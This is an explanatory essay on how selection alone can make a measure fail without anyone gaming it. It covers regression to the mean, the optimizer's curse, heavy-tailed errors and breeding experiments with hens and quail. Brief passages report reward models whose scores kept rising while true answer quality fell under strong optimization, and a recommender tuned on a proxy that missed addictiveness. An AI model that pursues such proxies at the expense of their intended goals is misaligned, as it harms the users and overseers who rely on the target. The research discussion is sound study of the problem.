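# Goodhart effects from selection without intentional gaming

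## How can a measure fail when nobody games it?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it to make decisions. The usual explanation is gaming, where people find out what earns a high score and supply that instead of good work. But a measure can also fail through selection alone. When an institution keeps whatever scores well and drops whatever scores badly, it changes the make-up of the group, and the group can get worse at what the institution cares about even if no member changes its behavior. Part of this process is regression to the mean, and natural selection is a version of it with copying added.

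In a hypothetical research field of 100 laboratories, fifty run every experiment twice before publishing and produce four papers a year each. The other fifty run each experiment once and produce eight. All of them report their results honestly and believe their methods are sound. A funder wants reliable findings but has no time to check them, so it counts papers and stops funding the twenty laboratories with the fewest. All twenty are from the group that runs experiments twice, which leaves thirty of those laboratories and fifty that run experiments once. Averaged across laboratories, yearly output rises from 6 papers to 6.5 and the number of runs per experiment falls from 1.5 to about 1.4, even though no laboratory has lowered its standards.

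If the funder then fills the twenty vacant places with people who trained in the surviving laboratories, and those people keep the habits they learned, selecting by the same count next year will shift laboratories in the same direction again. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that something like this has happened in real science, based partly on a model of laboratories that never cheat.

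In the invented field, the institution wants reliable findings (the target) but bases its choices on the paper count (the proxy), which it can measure. Institutions can rarely do without a proxy. Braganza (2022) points out in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that a journal would ideally know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but nobody has that information yet. Resources are also limited, so a test can hold only so many questions and a journal can ask only so many reviewers.

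Gaming means raising one's score on purpose, knowing how the measure works, without serving the target. The units here are the laboratories, which the funder scores and then keeps or drops. In other cases the units are job applicants, investment funds, animals or computer models. Selection is a change in a population's make-up that occurs because some units survive or leave copies more than others do. Within-unit change is a change in the units themselves, or between a unit and its copies, whatever the cause. Within-unit change was zero in the funder's first round, so selection caused all of the change.

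### Where the two laws come from

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for a monetary aggregate, which is one of several ways of adding up the money in an economy. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had picked. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account evidently by the economist Charles Goodhart himself, gives this background. Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a humorous, throwaway line, based on limited empirical observation. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary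 Management*, described Britain's experience with the system it had adopted in 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

Goodhart explains the law through behaviour. He connects it with the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that people change what they do when an authority changes how it controls them. He adds that the authorities may also change their own conduct so they can claim success. But some of the breakdown in the monetary episode may have needed no reaction from anyone. The banks chose each aggregate for its good record. Part of a good record is usually luck, which does not carry over, so the chosen aggregates' records were likely to worsen more than the others'. It is unclear how much this contributed, because the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 disturbed the same relationships.

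The wording most people know came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin in 1996 to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the score people aim at, so it is the proxy, not the target in the sense used above.

The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell set out what is now called Campbell's law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), first given as a talk in 1974. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He gave the example of an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave schoolchildren extra teaching and were paid according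 to gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. He also described an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led them to conduct quick, ineffective interviews.

In all these cases, somebody responds to the measure. The contractors did, and so did the interviewers, whether or not they thought about it. Neither law, as first stated, was about a funder who simply keeps some laboratories and drops others.

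### Four variants, and which of them need a responding agent

The wider usage owes a good deal to Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the target, sets a threshold on the proxy, and admits only what scores above it. They then distinguish four ways in which the relationship between proxy and target can collapse:

- Regressional: the proxy is the target plus noise, so choosing high scores also chooses favourable noise.
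- Extremal: choosing very high scores leads into a region where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator intervenes in the system, and the intervention breaks the link between proxy and target.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, act in ways that spoil the proxy.

Only the adversarial variant needs an agent who responds to the measure. The causal variant needs only the regulator to act. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain, which fails even though umbrellas do go with rain and no one is cheating. In the regressional and extremal variants, applying a threshold to the measure is enough to cause failure. Picking basketball players by height alone, another example from Demski and Garrabrant, will on average yield a team less good than its height suggests, even if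 no player has heard of the rule. For the extremal variant, Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A rule relating measured wind speed to damage will then be wrong at the top of the scale.

Demski and Garrabrant observe that people who cite Goodhart most often have the adversarial variant in mind. One could fairly argue that only this variant deserves his name, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what the original authors discussed. But the label matters less than the fact that two of the four mechanisms operate even on units that do nothing.

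"Fail" covers two different outcomes here. If the proxy is the target plus pure noise, the units above the threshold are still better than average, though less good than their scores suggest. A regulator who knows this can discount the scores and still choose the highest. The failure is worse for the hundred laboratories, because their paper counts depended not only on competence but also on the time saved by skipping the repeat run, which worked directly against the target. Manheim and Garrabrant treat an ignored extra cause of the proxy as, in the simplest case, additional noise, which worsens the regressional effect. When the extra cause also works against the target, selection can leave the chosen group below the average of the group it came from, and discounting the scores will not fix that.

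### Three routes to the same failure

Suppose a field's rigour has fallen since its funders began counting papers. There are at least three ways it could have happened.

The researchers may have gamed the count. Smaldino and McElreath describe a demonstration of how easily the h-index can be inflated. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. Some researchers wrote six fake papers under an invented name, filled them with citations to their own work and put them on a university server. Google Scholar indexed the papers, and the researchers' h-indices rose sharply.

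Or the researchers' habits may have drifted, without a plan, toward whatever was rewarded. A scientist who tries a smaller sample, gets a publishable result and is praised for it will probably use a small sample again, and may sincerely consider this efficient. Smaldino and McElreath, discussing why weak study designs persist, quote Vankov and colleagues as saying that scientists respond to incentives "consciously or unconsciously". The employment office could have worked the same way, without anyone there deciding to interview badly.

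Finally, the researchers may not have changed at all. The careful ones lost their funding and the quick ones kept theirs.

The last of these three explanations is the least intuitive, but an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) helps. Suppose every child in a room can read because someone at the door admitted only children who already could. The admission rule fully explains why the room contains only readers, but it doesn't explain why any particular child can read. That depends on how the child was taught, perhaps by her mother or at school. Similarly, the funder's count explains why most of the surviving laboratories are quick, but not why a given laboratory runs its experiments only once.

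The biologist Richard Lewontin drew the corresponding distinction between two kinds of evolutionary theory. In a transformational process, the population changes because its members all change in the same way. A collection of stars, the standard example, grows older because every star in it does. In a variational process, the population changes because the proportions of different kinds of members shift, even if each member stays the same. Darwin's theory is variational. Smaldino and McElreath use the example of giraffes, whose necks grew longer over the generations because animals with longer necks got more food and left more offspring, not because individual animals stretched. Most adults, including educated ones, do not think of biological evolution this way, so they may also assume that when an institution declines, the people in it have declined.

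Academic specialities reinforce the habit. As Braganza notes, economic models typically explain outcomes through the decisions of well-informed individuals, while models of cultural evolution focus on the practices people learn from supervisors and peers and largely leave out individual purposes. Economists who find a corrupted measure therefore tend to look for the incentive, while researchers who study cultural evolution tend to ask whose practices spread.

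Real cases mix intentional gaming with selection. A cheat may invent a trick that honest people later learn from a successful supervisor as normal procedure. Smaldino and McElreath stress that strategic innovations can spread fast even if they are rare, because selection can act on a single instance. So finding a few cheats does not show that cheating explains the trend.

### The fixed-behaviour test

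One can distinguish the ways a measure can fail by asking whether it would still fail if every unit's behaviour were fixed and no unit knew what the measure was.

The problem would remain for the hundred laboratories, since the funder's cut works just as well on laboratories that have never heard of it. It would disappear for the Texarkana contractors, who could not have taught the answers to the final test if their lessons had been fixed beforehand and they had known nothing about it. For the employment office, the answer depends on why interviews got shorter on average. Fixing the interviewers' behaviour removes the problem if the same staff stay on and shorten their interviews, but changes nothing if the office dismisses its slower interviewers and keeps the fast ones. Average interview length falls in both cases, so one would have to follow individual interviewers over time to tell them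 apart.

Both halves of the test are necessary. Units that don't know about the measure can't game it, but their habits can still drift, because a reward can shape the behaviour of someone who has no idea what triggers it. Fixed behaviour rules out both gaming and drift, but only from the time observation begins. A laboratory that switched to single runs ten years ago because it expected to be judged by paper counts would have fixed habits now, and we would wrongly class it as innocent unless we also checked what it knew.

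The answer can also depend on what counts as the unit. If a laboratory head replaces two careful assistants with two quick ones, that is selection if the units are assistants, but within-unit change if the units are laboratories. Where new units copy old ones, "fixed" has to cover the copying as well, so the student must do as the supervisor did. The test is awkward to apply to a system such as an AI model under gradient descent (training that repeatedly moves a model's parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces its error), because the whole procedure consists of altering the unit.

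"Without gaming" describes the people being measured. Those who measure them may still be at fault, since somebody usually chose the criterion. The funder decided to count papers, and could have known that repeat runs take time. It may have chosen the count out of haste, because a number is easy to defend, or because it cared less about reliable findings than it claimed. Braganza allows for this last possibility when he notes that one can regard an institution's official goal as a mere public justification. Sometimes no single person chose the criterion. Smaldino and McElreath quote Terry McGlynn, an academic who had sat on a number of search committees and could not remember anybody looking at the candidates' papers, only at how many there were and in which journals. If enough committees behave like that, a field acquires a criterion that nobody drew up or voted on. Rules against misconduct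 would not change this, because the applicants are not breaking any.

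## What does one round of selection do to a measure?

The simplest kind of selection is a filter, in which an institution scores a group once and keeps the highest scorers without making copies of them. If the score and the target are jointly normal, the chosen group's mean target value is r times i standard deviations above the population mean. Here r is the correlation between score and target across the whole population, and i is the selection intensity, which is how many standard deviations the chosen group's mean score lies above the population mean.

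### The normal case

Write M for the score and G for the target, each in standard deviations from its own population mean. Units with a score of m then have an average target of rm. Averaging over everyone chosen gives

$$E[G \mid \text{chosen}] = r\,E[M \mid \text{chosen}] = r\,i.$$

If the institution keeps the top fraction α, and z is the cutoff score in standard deviations above the mean, then i = φ(z)/α, where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. For the top 1%, z is 2.33 and i is 0.0267/0.01, or 2.67. With r = 0.5, the chosen units are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the measure, but only 1.33 above it on the goal.

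Units picked for being extreme on one measurement are, on average, less extreme on any other measurement that is imperfectly correlated with it. This is regression to the mean, the mechanism behind the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

The correlation between score and target also falls inside the chosen group, because the scores there are all similar. Statisticians call this range restriction. To see how large the fall is, split the target into rM, which the score predicts, and a remainder with variance 1 − r² that is unrelated to the score. Choosing on the score squeezes the first part and leaves the remainder alone. If u is the standard deviation of scores inside the chosen group, as a fraction of its value in the population, then u² = 1 − i(i − z), and the correlation inside the group is

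$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

For the top 1%, u² is 1 − 2.665 × 0.339, or about 0.097, so u is 0.31. The correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.155/√0.774, which is about 0.18. The same formulas give the results for other cut-offs when r = 0.5:

| Share kept | Mean score | Mean target | Correlation inside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
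| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Top one in a million | 4.95 | 2.47 | 0.11 |

If we draw two units at random from the whole population, the one with the higher score has the higher target value two times in three. Among the top 1% by score, this happens only about 55% of the time, so the score is little help in ranking the selected units. Tightening the filter still raises the mean target value, but someone who checks the measure only on the selected units, as an employer might when validating a hiring test, could conclude that it never worked.

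Repeated selection also reduces variation in the target itself. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1977 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which successive rounds of promotion remove the least skilled until those who remain are all very good and barely differ. Data on school superintendents in Wisconsin largely fitted the model, since the chances of promotion or dismissal did not vary between individuals.

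So if r is positive, a filter on normal scores cannot leave the group worse than average. The simplest way for selection to do harm is for r to be negative. In the invented field of 100 laboratories, the correlation between papers per year and runs per experiment was −1. The funder's cut raised the mean paper count by a quarter of a standard deviation and lowered the mean number of runs by the same amount, as the formula predicts. The formula applies even though those counts were not normal, because it only requires the average target to change linearly with the score.

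### The optimizer's curse

Regression to the mean also affects choices based on forecasts. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, its true value is on average lower than the estimate, even if each estimate was unbiased before the choice.

The argument doesn't depend on normal distributions. The estimate for the best option is right on average, and the highest estimate is at least as high as that one. The chosen option cannot be worth more than the best option, so its estimate is too high on average, unless the errors never affect the choice.

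Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth zero, with normal errors of standard deviation 1 in the estimates. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment is smaller if the options really differ, because errors then decide the choice less often. If the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but should still expect a disappointment of 0.54. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the incorrect figures originally published for options that differ, including the 0.54, which was first printed as 0.22.

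Their remedy is to shrink each estimate toward a prior expectation before comparing it with the others. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean μ and variance τ², and each estimate x adds an independent normal error with variance σ². The expected true value given the estimate is then

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - \mu).$$

The fraction is the square of the correlation between estimate and true value. With r = 0.5 it is one quarter, so the error has three times the variance of the target. Someone who treated the raw scores in the earlier example as direct estimates of the target would expect the top 1% to average 5.33 target standard deviations above the mean. The shrunken estimate is 1.33, which matches the group's actual average.

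If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the decision-maker makes the same choice but expects less from it. If reliability varies, shrinkage can change the choice. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. An estimate of 4 with error variance 3 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 2 with error variance 1/3 shrinks only to 1.5, so the second option has the higher expected value.

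This requires knowing τ² and σ². *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing among funding opportunities, argues that Bayesian remedies are often unrealistic for this reason, and that it is a mistake to force all uncertainty into precise probabilities. The objection is less serious for an institution that scores hundreds of similar applicants, because it can score some of them twice to learn the size of the errors, then work out how much the applicants really differ. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis similarly infers the spread of true values from the whole set of estimates. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, both Smith and Winkler's paper and an article by the blogger a year later used this approach. But a funder comparing five very different projects has little data for estimating the spread, so its prior will be close to guesswork.

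### When the top performers are worse than the next best

So far, a higher score has always meant a higher expected target among equally reliable units. Denrell and Liu (2012) showed in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that this can fail at the very top. In their model, as Liu and Tsay describe it, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early luck reinforces itself. For example, a song that happens to get early listeners may attract many more. Merit varies less between performers than the strength of this reinforcement does, so the most extreme results tend to come from performers with strong reinforcement. The performers with the highest expected merit are those just below the top.

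A simpler invented example shows how the ranking can reverse. The target has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nine in ten units have reliable scores, with a normal error of variance 0.25, and the rest have unreliable scores, with a normal error of variance 8. Among units that score 2.5, about three quarters have reliable scores, and the average target for the whole group is about 1.5. Among units that score 4, fewer than one in ten have reliable scores, and the average target is only about 0.7. An institution that admitted only units scoring around 4 would do better than one that picked at random, but worse than one that admitted units scoring around 2.5.

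Liu and Tsay analyzed 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. For acts that reached the top 20, the next single was predicted to peak no higher than about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. This fits the model, but the next single's position is an imperfect measure of talent because audiences can also tire of a famous act. In Liu and Tsay's exploratory survey of academics, the dip was in the middle of the range rather than at the top. Moderately highly cited papers got fewer votes for impact as their citations rose, particularly in management research.

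### The tail of the error

A very high score must come from a high target value, a large error or some of each. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) explains that when one component has a much fatter tail than the other, it usually accounts for the highest scores. So if the error has the much fatter tail, a very high score is mostly a sign of a large error. In 1961, the statistician Bruno de Finetti gave an example of a Bayesian who knows the noise is fat-tailed and therefore discounts outliers.

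A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Let M = G + X, where M is the measure, G is the target, and X is an error independent of G, all now on the target's scale. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved two theorems about the mean of G among units with M above a threshold t, as t rises without limit.

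Their first theorem gives conditions under which extreme selection achieves nothing:

- G has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.
- The tail of G is sufficiently lighter than the tail of X. Formally, for some p > 1, the ratio t^p P(G > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

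The mean target value of units above the threshold then returns to the mean of the whole population. When the threshold is very high, a poor unit is almost as likely as a good one to have an error large enough to carry it over. The selected units are therefore close to a random sample with respect to the target.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the mean target above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. G must have a finite mean and no upper bound, and the error's tail must fall so fast that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero. Normal errors satisfy the tail condition, but exponential errors do not because that ratio stays constant.

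El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed specific pairs of distributions, also with independent errors. They tracked both the mean target and the correlation between score and target within the top-scoring fraction. They call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation becomes zero and strong if it becomes negative.

| Target | Error | What happens as selection tightens |
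|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Mean target rises to a plateau; correlation reaches exactly zero |
| Normal | Normal | Correlation falls toward zero extremely slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law, exponent above 3 and not equal to 4 | Mean target rises, then falls back to the unselected mean; correlation turns negative, then approaches zero |
| Power law, exponent above 3 | Power law, exponent above 3 | Correlation approaches 1 if the error's tail is thinner, and turns negative if it is sufficiently thicker |

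Score and target can be negatively correlated among the top scorers even when the error is independent of the target, because of how power laws behave. If the error's density falls as x to the power −β, errors above a large value x exceed it by x/(β − 2) on average. A unit with a lower target needs a larger error to clear the threshold, so it also tends to overshoot by more. Among the units that clear the threshold, those with lower targets therefore tend to score higher.

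With independent heavy-tailed errors of this kind, the mean target eventually returns to the population average as the cut-off rises. The institution then does no worse than if it had chosen at random, so the harm is only relative to a more moderate cut-off, which would have kept some of the gain.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, for a correlation of r, it can be counterproductive to keep a share of candidates smaller than about √(1/r² − 1). That means keeping at least about half the candidates when the correlation is 0.9, and at least 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. As a general rule, this is far too cautious. If the score and the target are normally distributed, selecting the top 1% with a correlation of only 0.5 still gains 1.33 standard deviations. Even with power laws, the harm may appear only under extreme selection. With a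 very accurate score, a target exponent of 7 and an error exponent of 3.5, the correlation turned negative only when about one in four million candidates was selected. To know whether the rule applies, an institution has to know how often extreme errors occur, but it will have seen few of them because they are rare.

Repeated elimination can produce the same rise and fall without an explicit high threshold. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill. A firm's performance was its skill plus its luck, which was fixed for life. In every period, new firms, half of them highly skilled on average, replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck was normally distributed, the share of highly skilled firms rose over time. When luck came from a very heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with one degree of freedom), the share rose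 at first and then fell back close to 50%.

Because each firm's luck was permanent, surviving more rounds only meant having cleared a higher threshold. When Denrell and colleagues redrew the luck in every period, the share of skilled firms rose throughout under both distributions. So repeating a selection helps if the errors are new each round, but repeating it with the same errors only raises the original threshold.

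### When the error depends on the target

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails for the hundred laboratories because the worse ones had larger errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption in two cases.

In the first case the target and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Above a high threshold m, the mean target is approximately

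$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,m.$$

If the target varies more than the error (a > b), the mean target grows without limit even though the correlation inside the chosen group goes to zero. The paper calls this outcome "benign". A covariance cannot be below −√(ab), so a > b guarantees that a + c is positive. But if the error varies more than the target and moves strongly against it, a + c can be negative, and selection then lowers the mean target from the start, even when the tails are light. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the correlation between score and target is −0.35, and the top 1% of scorers average 0.94 standard deviations below the mean on the target.

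In the second case, the target is exponential and the error follows a power law, with large errors paired with small targets. As the threshold rises, the mean target among the selected items falls toward zero, its lowest possible value, instead of returning to the population average. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what one might expect from the independent case. This result depends on how the paper links error to target, so it does not show that lighter tails are generally worse.

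If a measure's error depends on the target, selection can lower the target even when the error averages zero at every target level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the error also has the same variance at every level, but its tail is thicker where the target is lower. The target has an exponential tail extending downward from zero. As selection becomes more extreme, it favours units with thicker-tailed errors, so the mean target among the selected units falls without limit.

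Kwa and colleagues give a milder example with light tails. The target is standard normal. Units with targets between −1 and 1 have a normal error of variance 4, and all other units have no error. Almost every unit above a high threshold then comes from the noisy middle band, because a unit outside the band can pass only if its target alone exceeds the threshold, which is much rarer. Kwa and colleagues state that the mean target of the selected units tends to zero as the threshold rises. Working through the example gives a limit of 1 instead, because units at the top of the band need slightly smaller errors to pass than the rest of the band. In either case the gain is bounded, whereas with an independent normal error it would grow without limit.

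El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The measure used to choose the algorithm's settings underestimated how addictive the content was. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the content's true value to the user. The best setting had a true value of 56,539, but the setting that scored highest on the measure had a true value of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that this simplified model is not compelling evidence about real systems.

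Some evidence from real systems also suggests that a measure's errors depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, trained to score another model's answers as people would. On 16,000 answers written by a chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, although its scores on random text were harder to classify. If light-tailed errors are independent of quality, the true quality of the answers should keep improving as selection on the score gets stronger. In earlier experiments, however, quality eventually declined. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors depend on quality, though they allow that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails.

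## What changes when the winners are copied?

When scores are normally distributed, filtering on a measure that is positively correlated with the target always raises the group's average on the target. This is no longer guaranteed when copies of the winners replace the members that were filtered out, because winners can be better than average on the target while what they pass on is worse than average.

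Darwin's theory of natural selection requires that individuals differ, that their differences affect how many offspring they leave, and that offspring resemble their parents. A filter lacks the third condition, inheritance. Inheritance doesn't require genes, since students can pick up a supervisor's habits. But animal breeders have the most exact theory of inheritance, and their animals cannot game the measure. Some people also use breeding as an analogy for AI training.

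### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of one round of selection with

$$R = h^2 S.$$

The selection differential S is how far the mean of the chosen parents lies above the mean of their generation. The response R is how far the mean of their offspring lies above that same mean. The heritability h² is the share of a trait's variance that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. If a breeder keeps the top 20% of animals by score, the selection intensity is 1.40, meaning that the parents average 1.40 standard deviations above their generation's mean. With a heritability of 0.36, their offspring average 0.36 × 1.40 = 0.50 standard deviations above that mean. The rest of the parents' lead came from feed, housing or luck, which their offspring do not inherit.

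Selecting on one trait also changes others. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for this correlated response:

$$CR_2 = i\,h_1 h_2\,r_g\,\sigma_2.$$

Trait 1 is the one the breeder selects on, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2. The genetic correlation r_g measures how closely the genetic influences on the two traits go together. It can arise because one gene affects both traits, or because separate genes lie close together on a chromosome and tend to pass to offspring together. Anyone who simply measures the animals observes a different correlation:

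$$r_p = h_1 h_2\,r_g + e_1 e_2\,r_e, \qquad e_x = \sqrt{1 - h_x^2}.$$

The environmental correlation r_e comes from conditions that affect both traits, such as good feed that improves growth and health. Because r_g and r_e can have opposite signs, the observed correlation may have the wrong sign for predicting how selection on one trait will change the other.

Suppose the proxy has a heritability of 0.36 and the target 0.25, the genetic correlation is −0.3, and the environmental correlation is +0.3. The observed correlation is then −0.09 + 0.21, or about +0.12. If the breeder keeps the top 20% by proxy score and breeds only from them, the averages in standard deviations from the old mean are as follows:

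| | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen parents | +1.400 | +0.165 |
| Part due to genes | +0.504 | −0.126 |
| Part due to environment | +0.896 | +0.291 |
| Offspring | +0.504 | −0.126 |

The parents are better than average on the target only because they had good conditions. Their genes for the target are worse than average, and the offspring inherit the genes but not the conditions. The breeder's equation would multiply the parents' lead of 0.165 by the target's heritability and wrongly predict a small improvement, because it applies only to the trait used to select the parents.

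If these quantities stayed constant for ten generations, the proxy would rise by 5 standard deviations and the target would fall by about 1.3. Within any one generation, though, animals with higher proxy scores would still be slightly better on the target, on average. Only a comparison between generations would reveal the decline. Laboratories could work the same way. A rich laboratory can afford both more papers and more repeat runs, so the two are correlated across the field, but students who leave it take its habits with them without having its money.

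Dairy cattle may be a real example. One set of estimates that Rauw and colleagues collected for milk yield and leg problems has a genetic correlation of +0.27 and an environmental correlation of −0.18. If milk yield had a heritability of 0.3, which is within the usual range, high-yielding cows would tend to have fewer leg problems unless leg problems were more than about 50% heritable. Breeding from those cows would still increase leg problems. However, estimates of genetic correlations are imprecise and often differ between herds.

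With extra assumptions, both response formulas follow from the Price equation. This identity splits any change in a population average into a selection term and a within-unit term.

### Why the link decays

The genetic correlation depends on the frequency of each gene variant, and selection changes those frequencies. Suppose 20 genes each have a variant that raises both proxy and target, while 10 others each have a variant that raises the proxy and lowers the target. All effects are the same size, and every variant starts at 50%. The genetic correlation is then (20 − 10)/(20 + 10), or +0.33.

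Now suppose an animal's chance of breeding depends on the proxy and, half as strongly, on the target. A variant that is good for both has a net advantage of 1.5, against 0.5 for a trade-off variant, so its log-odds grow three times as fast. By the time the trade-off variants reach a frequency of 73%, the variants that are good for both have reached 95%. Nearly every animal now has them, so they no longer explain much of the difference between animals, and the genetic correlation has fallen to −0.37. Selecting on the proxy alone would have raised the target at the start, but would lower it now.

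This mechanism requires some selection on the target. If selection acted on the proxy alone, both kinds of variant in the example would spread equally fast and the correlation would stay the same. Livestock are nearly always under some selection for health and fertility, because an animal that dies young or cannot conceive leaves no offspring, however well it scores on the proxy.

The link can also decay because bodies have limited resources. Rauw and colleagues describe Rendel's 1963 suggestion that two traits may draw on the same supply, such as energy from feed. Selection can improve one trait by enlarging the supply, which helps both, or by diverting more of it to that trait, which harms the other. Once the supply reaches a limit, selection can only divert it, and the genetic correlation between the traits becomes negative.

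Records from dairy cattle fit this pattern. A 1993 review by Nebel and McGilliard, which Rauw and colleagues cite, found little or no association between milk yield and fertility in data collected before 1970. After 1975, as yields rose, studies more often found that high-yielding cows were less fertile. But these were observed correlations, not genetic ones, and farm management affects them. For example, farmers may give a valuable cow more chances to conceive before culling her. The trend therefore supports the idea of a decaying link but doesn't show which mechanism caused it.

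### Muir's hens

When hens share a cage, the farmer wants the whole cage to lay many eggs, but a breeder who scores hens individually measures only each hen's own output. Suppose a gene makes a hen compete harder for food, so that she lays one extra egg and each of her 11 cagemates lays a tenth of an egg less. The cage loses 0.1 eggs overall, yet the hen with the gene has the highest score in the cage.

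Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give the general condition. If a breeder picks the best individuals from groups of n unrelated animals, the population's average output changes in proportion to

$$\sigma_D^2 + (n-1)\,\sigma_{DS}.$$

Here σ_D² is the variance in animals' genetic effects on their own output, and σ_DS is the covariance between those effects and their genetic effects on each groupmate. In a cage of 12, output falls if the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than one eleventh of the variance. Ellen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which selecting individual flour beetles for larger populations made the next generation's population smaller.

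The geneticist William Muir selected whole cages instead. In an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns, he housed each sire's daughters together and kept or rejected each family as a group. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days and the daily laying rate from 52% to 68%, so annual egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

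The unselected hens lived alone, so conditions in the shared cages could have improved over the years without the comparison showing it. A later trial makes it less likely that such improvements explain the whole change. Durham (2009) reports in *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard* that mortality in communal cages was 20% for the group-selected line, 54% for the control line and 89% for a commercial line. Durham also reports that deaths from aggression and cannibalism among birds with untrimmed beaks increased about tenfold in one commercial line during more than 20 years of selection for egg production.

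In the hen experiment, the high mortality of commercial hens is consistent with harm from individual selection, but their different ancestry could also have contributed. According to Craig and Muir (1996), the companion paper on the hens' behaviour, the group-selected stock came from the control stock, while the commercial hens were a separate strain. The experiment is often described as a direct contest between group and individual selection, and *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) states that both methods started from the same population and that individual selection made survival worse. The 1996 design does not support such a strong claim.

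In a fairer test, Muir (2005), in *Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding Programs*, selected two lines of Japanese quail for weight at six weeks. In one line, he considered only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight, while in the other he also counted its estimated effect on its cagemates. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* gives the results after 23 cycles. The line selected on both effects gained 0.52 ± 0.25 grams per hatch. The other line gained no weight, and its mortality rose by 0.32 ± 0.15 deaths per hatch. Both estimates are only about twice their uncertainty, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size.

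Muir and colleagues later showed that housing alone could account for much of the difference. They used the same statistical method to select two lines of quail for weight at 43 days, with 16 birds to a cage. In one line the cagemates were half-siblings or closer, and in the other they came from different sires. The line housed with relatives gained 1.30 grams per cycle, against 0.13 for the other line, and had lower mortality (6.6% against 8.5%). When a quail harms its relatives, it worsens its own family's records, so the family is less likely to be selected.

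Their genetic estimates also show why the mixed cages made so little progress. The variance σ_D² was 24.6 and the covariance was −1.2. With 15 cagemates, competition cancels 15 × 1.2 = 18 of the 24.6, leaving 6.6 for selection on individuals to use.

### Side effects in poultry, pigs and cattle

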